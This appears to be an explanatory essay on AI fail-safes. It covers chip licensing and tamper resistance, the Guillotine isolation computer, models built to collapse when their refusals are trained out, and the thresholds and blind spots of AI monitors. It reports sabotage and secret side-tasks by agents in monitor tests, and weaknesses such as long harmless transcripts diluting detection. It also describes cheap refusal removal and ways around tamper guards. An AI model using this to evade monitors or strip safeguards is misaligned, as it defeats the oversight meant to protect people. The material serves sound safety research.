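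Zeroisation makes a bank's security module useless because the module's purpose is to hold and use keys. An AI chip can multiply numbers without a key, so its designers have to make it depend on one. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the chip's firmware or its factory-tuned settings, so that it cannot start properly without its key. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because one employee who leaked the firmware could unlock every chip of that type. A FlexHEG device without its key also could not read encrypted data from its partners or prove its identity. That would keep it out of an approved cluster, but an attacker might remove the guard and build their own cluster.

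Against attackers who will do this openly, Petrie and Aarne consider permanently destroying the chip. A capacitor could send a damaging voltage through it, thousands of one-way fuses could change its circuits, or a thin layer of reactive material could burn its surface. Like the kicker magnets at CERN, these methods all need stored energy and a working trigger. If the battery powering the sensors ran flat, a bank module would lose its keys and stop, but a chip that relied on a capacitor would lose its protection and keep working.

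Another method needs no battery. The enclosure's wall contains a conducting mesh, and the device calculates its key from the mesh's electrical properties each time the key is needed. Drilling through the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer calculate the correct key. Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

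Putting any of this around an AI chip is difficult because the chip may give off 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening that lets in air or liquid to cool it could also let in tools. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build, but then nobody could replace a broken part without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne think a hostile state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate what this would cost per chip.

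Tamper evidence is cheaper than tamper-proofing. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveys ways to keep an inspected military system in its approved state. They include taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, scrambling the code to make it hard to alter, and monitoring the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run. These methods can't halt a system by themselves, but they could lead to a halt if the system needs a licence that expires, because an inspector who found evidence of tampering could have the next licence withheld. CNAS therefore recommends tamper-evident chips with occasional inspections as an early step, and tamper-proof chips later.

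### A machine that pulls out its own cables

A licence works on chips wherever they are. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer for models kept in a known building, which isolates the model it runs and can physically disconnect itself. The paper compares the computer's physical fail-safes to those of nuclear plants.

Guillotine runs the model and its supervising software on separate processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores have no direct connection to the network, storage or the AI chips that do most of its calculations. They have to write each request to shared memory, and a supervising core examines it before passing it on. Removing the supervising cores would therefore cut the model off from all three.

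The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally through the supervisor |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all contact with devices, but its memory stays powered for inspection |
| Offline | All the cores lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect reversibly |
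| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

The supervising cores and an administrators' console exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. Mickens and colleagues sensibly chose a level that staff can reverse for this automatic response, because a faulty console is much more likely to interrupt the heartbeats than an escaping AI. However, going offline erases the model's working memory, so investigators might have preferred the "severed" level.

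Seven administrators control the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. An AI would therefore need to manipulate five of them, either to loosen its restrictions or to prevent the others from tightening them. The drawback is that three mistaken or malicious administrators can shut the machine down.

The paper does not specify whether the cable disconnectors would work during a power failure. To copy a reactor faithfully, an engineer would hold the connectors together with an electromagnet, so that a spring would pull them apart if the current failed. Guillotine also has no effect on a copy of a model running on an ordinary computer, a limit that Mickens and colleagues acknowledge when they call for laws requiring dangerous models to run on Guillotine.

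### Who holds the key, and what mistakes cost

A licensing system has to protect its signing key against both theft and destruction. A thief who obtained the key could issue unlimited licences, which would be equivalent to a reactor's shutdown system failing to trip, but on every chip at once. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would eventually stop every chip permanently. Petrie's 2025 design includes backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several independent parties. For shorter interruptions, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup routes.

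Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier to refuse a licence. If a licence needed signatures from four of six governments, any three could withhold it. Foreign customers have reason to worry, because a government that controls the licences can disable their data centres by letting the licences expire. CNAS argues that licences require neither secret monitoring nor a "back door", a hidden way into the chip. CNAS (2024) later gave Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of restrictive hardware that serves its owner, because it blocks illegitimate firmware and helps deter theft.

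Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible back doors. It said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. This argument is strong against a switch that responds to remote commands but weaker against Petrie's licences, which have no "off" command for a hacker to send. The political part of the objection still applies to the licences, because it does not matter to a foreign customer whether a government stopped its chips by sending a signal or by withholding one.

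False alarms are another cost, and FlexHEG's design goals include keeping them rare. If a tamper sensor wrongly destroyed its chip once in every 1,000 years of chip use, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about ten a year. At $30,000 each, that is $300,000, which a large data centre could absorb. If the same sensor protected a sealed rack of 72 chips, each false alarm would destroy about $2 million of equipment. Erasing a key is much cheaper if the manufacturer can inspect the chip and load a new one. Destruction makes sense only where the owner might openly seize the chips and no inspector could get in.

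Chips already in use are the hardest problem. Petrie thought in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 probably had the security features that a firmware licence needs. Regulators could press owners to install the licensing update by making it a condition of buying more chips, and the update would stop them from going back to older firmware. This might work on a company that wants to keep buying chips, but a smuggler would ignore it.

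Replacing old hardware takes years. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the security adequate. For guards built into the chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the changeover would therefore finish between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

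### What Congress is close to requiring

US lawmakers have focused on locating chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat chip smuggling into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that could support the act. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

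The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, but reports differ on whether that version requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press release, says that it mandates location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it does not force companies to install location tracking or remote disabling, and it counts some of their existing security practices as compliance. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on reporting unapproved movements of chips.

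By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The act had not become law by then, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) still described location trackers on some chips as part of the plan.

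Chip makers have generally disliked the proposal, according to Transformer. After the March vote, Nvidia said only that it was working closely with customers and the government on compliance.

Even on the stricter reading, the act would let officials learn that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but the chip would keep working there. The act would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, and an operating licence is an obvious candidate.

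## Models that lose their abilities when their safeguards are trained out

Older and smuggled chips run without a licence, so someone with such chips and a copy of a model's weights faces only the safeguards inside the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that this is the normal situation for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Models that their developers meant to restrict can also leak. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that Meta's Llama leaked onto a file-sharing network even though Meta required users to apply for access.

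*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which researchers trained the refusals out of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20.

A shutdown mechanism that still works after a model is copied would have to be part of the weights, so that the model loses its general abilities when somebody trains its refusals out. Since 2025, researchers have built small models that behave this way under some kinds of retraining.

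### Making removal expensive

Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing models" for models that are hard to retrain for harmful uses, though the models do not destroy themselves. The aim was to make harmful retraining need so much data or computing power that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch. Their method simulates an attacker's retraining while the developer is still training the model, and adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. In a small experiment, the method largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender but left it able to identify their profession.

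*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B. Its method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard. It repeatedly simulates attacks of 64 training steps and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. A second part of the training is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

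They then retrained the protected model in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and gave it multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2% after the attacks. Four other methods ended between 61% and 66%. But TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% even before the attacks, a large loss for users who never intended any harm. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

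TAR resembles Weingart's bank vault, because an attacker who gets through finds everything inside intact. Newer work has continued in this direction. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the data before training, which leaves an attacker less to recover. *Antibody* (2026) strengthens the model's refusals. It contrasts this approach with CTRAP, a "collapse trap" that makes the model lose its general ability if someone retrains it on harmful data.

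| Method | What it tries to do | What an attacker has if the refusals go |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Make harmful retraining cost more | A working model |
| TAR | Keep the safeguard through hundreds of training steps | A working model |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | A working model that knows less |
| *Antibody* | Make refusals harder to train out | A working model |
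| CTRAP and SEAM | Make harmful retraining damage all abilities | A useless model, if the method works |

Only CTRAP and SEAM (Wang and colleagues' method) are attempts at a fail-safe design. The other methods are designed to prevent the loss of the safeguard and include nothing to deal with that loss if it happens.

### The collapse trap in equations

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first examined methods that try to erase harmful knowledge from a model. They found that about 400 steps of harmful retraining made such models as harmful as undefended ones. They attributed this to the model's general ability to learn, which the erasure had left intact, so they decided to target that ability.

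Training a model means reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at a task. Yi and colleagues define a collapse loss, which is low when the model produces the same meaningless token e, such as "error", whatever the user has written:

L_collapse(θ) = average over ordinary dialogues of −(1/T) × Σ log p(e | all the text before position t; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, T is the number of tokens in the reply, and the sum runs over all T positions. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.9 at every position, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. A model that works normally might give it a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the loss would be about 9.2.

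Minimising this loss directly would simply ruin the model. CTRAP instead looks for weights that minimise:

L_alignment(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × ∇L_harmful(θ))

The first term is ordinary safety training, which rewards helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests. The second contains the trap. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so subtracting a gradient from the weights reduces that loss. Each training step works as follows:

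1. The program calculates the gradient of the harmful loss, using examples of harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. It subtracts α times this gradient from the weights. The result, θ′, is the model that an attacker would have after one step of harmful retraining.
3. It measures the collapse loss of θ′ on ordinary dialogues.
4. It adjusts the original weights θ to reduce the sum of the two terms, and discards θ′.

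The model in use therefore has to work well, while its simulated, slightly retrained copy has to be close to collapse. (The paper's discussion of its training curves describes the collapse loss as rising when the trap is triggered. Under the equation, it should fall.)

Yi and colleagues set both λ, the weight of the trap, and α, the size of the simulated step, to 0.1. The method is sensitive to these choices. In one test, 2.2% of exchanges with the retrained model were harmful at the standard settings, but 12.2% were harmful when λ was ten times larger or α ten times smaller. The equation covers only one step of harmful retraining, whereas the longest attack in their main tests took 1,000, so experiments are needed to show whether the damage accumulates over the other 999.

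### Why reducing one loss can raise another

SEAM makes the conflict between harmful retraining and general ability more explicit. For example, a model with just two weights might have one loss that measures how badly it reproduces harmful answers and another that measures how badly it does ordinary tasks. An attacker takes one training step to reduce the harmful loss, subtracting 0.1 times that loss's gradient from the weights.

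| | Ordinary model | Model with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the harmful loss | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the general loss | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Attacker's change to the weights | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Change in the harmful loss | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Change in the general loss | 0 | +0.2 |

For a small step, the change in the general loss is −0.1 times the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. In the ordinary model the gradients are at right angles, so the dot product is zero and the attacker's step leaves the general loss unchanged. In the model with a trap they point in opposite directions, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. An honest user who trains the same model on ordinary tasks moves the first weight the other way, which reduces the general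 loss by 0.1 and raises the harmful loss by 0.2.

SEAM trains a real model towards this arrangement by minimising the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed. Calculating exactly how to change the angle would take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate this by comparing gradients at nearby settings of the weights. They add one term that preserves refusals and another that raises the harmful loss in advance, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. When they left out the term that opposes the gradients, attacks hardly affected the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

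The mechanism partly resembles a reactor's inherent feedback, because the unwanted change causes an effect that opposes it. But a model's gradients change as its weights move, whereas the physics of uranium stays the same however hot the reactor gets, so the two-weight calculation is reliable only close to the starting point.

### What happened when researchers retrained the models

Wang and colleagues trained SEAM into Llama2-7b using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. They then attacked it with 1,000 other harmful examples over 250 training steps, and repeated each attack 20 times. The table shows how the results depended on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Harmfulness is the average score that an automatic classifier gave the model's answers. Ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where about 25 is close to guessing.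 Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model stopped refusing but kept its abilities. The SEAM model kept refusing under gentle retraining, and under strong retraining it collapsed and produced strings of unconnected words. At the intermediate rates it still refused and continued to run, but it had lost up to about a fifth of its ability. A reactor's control rods either drop or stay up, so this gradual decline gives a less definite safe state than a reactor shutdown.

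SEAM resisted diluted attacks without triggering the collapse. When harmful examples made up a fifth of otherwise ordinary training data, the SEAM model's ability score stayed at 50.8 and its harmfulness score rose only to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. By that standard, none of the attacks in their main series on Llama2 succeeded. They also tested four other models at five learning rates each, and two of those 20 combinations produced a compromised model. One Llama 3 model ended with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4, and another with 12.6 and 35.5. These are poor results for an attacker, since the undefended versions reached a harmfulness of about 78 with their abilities nearly intact. Under the paper's definition, both are still failures, like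 a reactor that doesn't shut down when it should, but Wang and colleagues report only strong robustness when they discuss these models.

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over their attacks, 4.0% of exchanges with the protected models were harmful, compared with 25.1% for unprotected ones. But on Google's Gemma2-9B, the share rose from 2.7% after retraining on 100 harmful examples to 11.3% after 500, whereas a collapsing model should have become less harmful as the attack continued. CTRAP clearly helped, since the share for the unprotected Gemma reached 65.5%, but retraining on more examples might have raised the protected model's share further.

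The main CTRAP results also measure harmfulness after an attack but not general ability. The evidence that the model collapsed comes from its training curves and a sample answer that repeats the word "error". Yi and colleagues assumed that the attacker uploads data to a company that does the retraining. Such a company could add its own checks, which are impossible once someone has downloaded the weights.

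Neither method interfered much with ordinary retraining in these tests. CTRAP models trained on film reviews, news categories or school mathematics scored within a point of undefended models on average, and SEAM models did about as well. Adding the CTRAP trap made safety training take 2.8 times as long, but a developer only has to do it once. Whether either method works on the largest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test SEAM on very large ones.

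### How the claims fared in other people's tests

When other researchers tested safeguards that were published as durable, most proved less durable than claimed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the first prominent warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used several case studies to show that tests can easily make these safeguards look more durable than they are, and asked researchers to limit each claim to a precisely defined kind of attack.

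*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of safeguards often find their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that the best results are several hundred steps when other teams do the testing.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They recorded the most harmful result among the settings that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Five had extra protection, including a version of Llama that Tamirisa and colleagues had trained with TAR and published. None of those five was designed to collapse, so we can infer little about CTRAP or SEAM from this result. But the 10% limit is a good rule for testing them too, because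 without it Hossain and colleagues found models that scored as harmful but had lost too much ability to give much practical help.

The evidence on SEAM is more direct. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested defences of the TAR and SEAM type against attacks that involved no harmful retraining. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examined a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard among others, also argues that resistance to harmful retraining is an incomplete measure of safety. Defences also erode under continued retraining, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sets out to explain why.

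Wang and colleagues had themselves reported a similar gap in an appendix. A known method that alters the weights directly, without harmful retraining, removed refusals from the SEAM model in 98% of tests, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Further training in more varied refusals reduced the SEAM figure to 36%.

These results show a difference between SEAM and a permit. The invoice agent stops whenever its gate is missing, whatever the cause. A SEAM model does not check whether its refusals are present. It is damaged when someone moves its weights in a particular direction, so it keeps all its abilities if its refusals disappear in another way.

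Other work from 2026 extends the idea to other ways of changing a model. Wang and colleagues mention Token Buncher, a self-destructive method against harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker trains the model with scores instead of example answers. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes models that degrade when their weights are rescaled or averaged with another model's. Each method guards against one more kind of change, but a developer who combined several would still need to show that they do not interfere with each other or with ordinary use.

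### Starting again from a clean copy

A collapsed model is hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 examples, going through them 50 times. Its ability score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best, about half the score it had before the collapse. They conclude that recovery might take as many resources as training a model from scratch.

An attacker has no reason to repair a model damaged this way, because reloading the original file takes minutes. Erasing the keys in a bank's security module works because the thief has only one module, whereas anyone can copy a weights file before modifying it. Preventing this would require something outside the weights, such as hardware that locks them to approved machines.

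Unlimited attempts make a small failure rate much more serious. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of removing the refusals without the model collapsing at any given setting, and the attempts are independent. After 40 attempts, the number of settings Hossain and colleagues tried for each combination, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The attacker chooses every test, can run them in private and needs only one success. A reactor's protection system faces upsets only occasionally, and nobody chooses them to find one it will miss.

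The developer doesn't find out about any of these attempts. A collapsed model sends no alert, and only the attacker can see that an attack has succeeded. With a hosted model, the company could at least notice suspicious training data and close the customer's account.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a form of "defensive deception" that might make repeated attempts less attractive. It changes what the model answers once its refusals are gone, rather than breaking the model. An attacker who sees a stream of "error" knows to reload the file, but one who receives a fluent, useless answer might not. Unlike a halt, this defense leaves the altered model running.

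### When an honest user sets off the trap

Legitimate retraining could also make a model of this kind lose its abilities. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that training a model on mathematics problems can break its safety training. It suggests that gradients from the new task at first move the weights almost at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, so the training looks harmless, but that the path can bend towards those directions as training continues. In a model designed to fail without its safeguards, this change in direction could presumably damage its abilities even though the user never meant to remove the safeguards.

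As a difficult test, Wang and colleagues trained the SEAM model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Its ability score rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests. This is reassuring for short retraining runs. But a hospital training a model on thousands of poisoning cases, or a security company training one on malicious code, would be using data much closer to the harmful examples used to build in the loss of ability. Neither Wang's team nor Yi's reports such a test.

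A false trip would usually do little harm, because an honest user can reload the original file as easily as an attacker can. The user loses the money spent on retraining and may have to give up on the new task. A partial collapse that nobody notices could do more harm. If a company retrained the invoice agent's model on its own records and the model lost a fifth of its ability, the agent's program would keep running and might begin to misread amounts. After a total collapse, the program would still send invoices to the model, which would answer with nonsense.

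The company would have to add a check that halts the agent when the model's abilities collapse. Before each session, the agent's program could test the model on 50 old invoices with known answers and start only if the model got no more than one or two wrong. This would protect an honest company from a damaged model, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who writes the program and can leave the check out.

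## Choosing the triggers and limiting false trips

A check on 50 old invoices halts the agent when its model has lost its abilities. Other triggers respond to the state of the safety components, and a designer can specify some of these triggers much more exactly than others. A component may be missing, altered, working properly and reporting danger, or running unaltered but no longer catching what its designers meant it to catch.

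| Trigger | What the system checks | Example for the invoice agent | Usual source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component absent | Whether a valid approval or heartbeat arrived in time | The gate has not answered for 30 seconds | Network faults |
| Component altered | Whether its fingerprint matches the released version | Somebody has replaced the gate's rules | An authorised update that nobody registered |
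| Component reports danger | Whether a monitor's score exceeds a threshold | A payment looks like fraud | Harmless behaviour that looks dangerous, and the reverse |
| Component ineffective | Whether it catches planted test cases | The gate approves a forbidden test payment | Dangers that the test cases do not resemble |

An operator can specify a safety component's absence or alteration exactly, because a short program can check for either. To detect absence, the program checks whether an approval with a valid signature arrived in time. Detecting alteration takes more care when the component is a monitor that uses a language model, because the operator has to fingerprint the model's weights, its instructions on what to look for, its threshold for raising a flag, and the settings that control how much it reads.

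Those last settings are easy to overlook. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check the agents its staff use. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor reads 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents but only about 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. Moving a coding agent into the miscellaneous category would cut its coverage more than a thousandfold, even though the monitor's model stayed the same.

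A report of danger depends on a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories such as "harmless" and "dangerous". Most classifiers produce a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the system trips.

Only a test can reveal a component that is present and unaltered but ineffective. A monitor can become ineffective when the operator upgrades the agent and the new model behaves in ways the monitor does not recognise. If a gate with fixed rules approves a test payment it should have blocked, that is reason enough to halt. But a monitor that catches 90% of bad transcripts (records of what an agent did) will miss about one test in ten even when working normally.

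Suppose the operator plants 20 test transcripts a day and halts the agents if the monitor misses seven or more. A healthy monitor would fail this test by chance about once in 14 months, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would fail on 94% of days. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI listed "automated probers", which regularly test whether controls work, among the measures it was adding.

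### How engineers choose a setpoint

A reactor's high-pressure trip also responds to a measured danger, but engineers can calculate its threshold. They start from the safety limit, a pressure that the cooling system must never exceed. Pressure keeps rising briefly after a trip begins, because the signal takes time to pass through the electronics and the rods take time to fall. Engineers simulate the worst upset to find how large this rise could be, then subtract it from the safety limit. This gives the analytical limit, the highest true pressure at which the trip may start. The instruments may read low, so engineers also subtract an allowance for measurement error to get the highest allowed setpoint.

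Here is the calculation with invented round numbers:

1. The safety limit is 190 bar. In the worst upset the pressure rises by 5 bar a second, and the trip takes 2 seconds to stop the rise. The analytical limit is 190 − 10 = 180 bar.
2. The sensor's calibration may be wrong by 2 bar, its reading may drift by another 2 bar between calibrations, and the electronics may add an error of 1 bar. These errors are independent, so all three are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. Engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares: √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 bar.
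3. Heat from an accident makes the sensor read 1 bar low. This error always has the same direction, so it counts in full.
4. The setpoint is 180 − 3 − 1 = 176 bar.

If the reactor normally runs at 155 bar, the pressure can rise by 21 bar before it causes a false trip. A faster trip or a more accurate sensor would allow a higher setpoint, which would reduce false trips without bringing the reactor closer to its safety limit. By contrast, moving the threshold of an existing classifier can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

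### What could serve as the limit for an AI system

The same method works for an AI system if the danger is a measurable quantity. Suppose the invoice agent's owner could survive losing €500,000. The agent can pay at most €10,000 a second, and a halt takes 20 seconds to take effect, so the agent could pay out up to €200,000 after the trip. Because the payment service reports some payments late, the running total may also be €50,000 too low. The agent should therefore trip when payments without a matching purchase order reach €250,000. If the halt took only 10 seconds, the setpoint could rise to €350,000.

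Theft of a model's weights is another measurable danger. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Mythos Preview describes limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect. If a weights file were 2 terabytes and the limit were 50 megabytes a second, copying it would take about 11 hours. To prevent a complete copy, a halt that took an hour to arrange would have to start before 1.82 terabytes had left. In practice an operator would set the trigger much lower than 1.82 terabytes, since few legitimate tasks send out even a tenth of that.

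Deception and sabotage have no comparable scale. A suspicion score of 0.8 does not mean that an agent is 80% of the way to causing harm, and nobody can calculate how much further the score might rise during a delay. Developers have to set the threshold by testing it on examples and considering how many alarms their staff can handle. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, a number that probably depends more on their available time than on an estimate of how many dangerous runs exist.

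A designer should look for a measurable limit first, even a crude one, and use a classifier for the dangers it doesn't cover. For example, a spending cap cannot detect fraud, but it limits the loss if the fraud detector fails.

### Ten dangerous runs in a million

Classifiers have particular trouble with rare dangers. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, 10 of which are dangerous. Suppose also that its monitor catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

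| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, but only about 1 in 126 of the runs it flags is dangerous. If a person needs 10 minutes to check each flag, the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day to find eight dangerous runs. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of 125, to 8 in a million.

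Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 10 dangerous runs would still raise about 1,000 false flags. Restricting the monitor to runs that are more likely to be dangerous helps far more. If 9 of the 10 dangerous runs were among the 10,000 with access to sensitive systems, the monitor would catch about 7 of those 9 and raise only 10 false flags.

Bait can also help limit false trips. OpenAI's plans include "deception-based tripwires", a term that usually refers to traps such as a fake password left where an intruder would find it. An honest agent has almost no reason to use the password, so even a rare alarm is likely to be real. Triggers that respond to a missing or altered safety component have a similar advantage, because harmless runs don't set them off while the gate is working, however many there are. An outage can still cause a false trip.

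### How often current monitors are right

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on monitors in use. Its April report compares two versions of a monitor that reads an agent's instructions and responses. The later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Material | Earlier version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempting a secret side-task (SHADE-Arena, with extended thinking) | 94% | 97% |
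| Successful sabotage by Mythos Preview (Minimal-LinuxBench) | 70% | 93% |
| A hard test set (MonitorBench Hard) | 90% | 87% |
| The same set, each case preceded by a long harmless transcript | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Almost all the ordinary traffic is presumably harmless, so the last row is close to a false-positive rate. The later version caught far more of the sabotage in the second row but flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic. A separate monitor that reads only the responses flagged 1.2% of traffic. It caught 96% of one set of stealthy attacks but only 72% of single responses written to contain dangerous reasoning.

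These rates are 3 to 12 times the 0.1% in the worked example, and the monitors may check a long run many times. If each check of a harmless run had an independent 1% chance of raising a flag, a run with 50 checks would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag, so a company could not halt a run on every flag.

Anthropic therefore adds a second stage, which discards 95% of first-stage flags before any person sees them. In a small test, staff hid five known attacks in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four. In the worked example, the same proportions would leave about 50 false flags and 6 real ones. The share of flags that are real would rise from 1 in 126 to about 1 in 9, but nearly four of the ten dangerous runs would escape instead of two. Anthropic reports two real misses of this kind, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor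 flagged both incidents, but the pipeline did not bring either to a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the second stage's focus on high-risk behaviour.

A missed attack matters less if the agent tries again, and Anthropic argues that it usually would. If an agent has many opportunities and attacks at each with the same small probability, it will attack exactly once at most about 37% of the time. Otherwise it will either never attack or attack at least twice, and a second attack gives the monitor another chance. This is a reasonable argument that a bad agent will eventually be discovered, and Anthropic applies it only to harm that the company can recover from. But a halt often has to work on the first attempt, and repeated attacks give little extra protection if the monitor misses all of them for the same reason.

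### Voting between monitors

Reactor designers reduce both kinds of error by making several channels vote. Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of missing a real danger and a 0.01 chance of raising a false alarm, and the channels fail independently.

| Rule for a trip | How a danger gets missed | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | It misses | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | Both miss | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
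| Two out of three | At least two miss | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two out of four | At least three miss | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

Under one-out-of-two, the system misses a danger only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But either channel can cause a false trip, so false trips nearly double. Two-out-of-three makes both errors about 33 times rarer than with a single channel. Adding a fourth channel makes missed trips about 75 times rarer still, because three channels must now fail together. There are four ways to choose those three, so the probability is about 4 × 0.01³. False trips double, because there are six possible pairs of channels instead of three.

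For the company with a million runs a day, one channel with these error rates would flag 10,000 harmless runs, two-out-of-three voting would flag 300 and two-out-of-four would flag 600. But a harmless run that triggers one monitor will often trigger the others too, so the real numbers for the two voting schemes would be higher.

Shared causes worsen the missed-trip figures even more. If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects every channel at once, the probability of a missed trip rises by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 under every rule.

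| Rule for a trip | Missed trip, all failures independent | Missed trip, 5% with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Two out of four | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |

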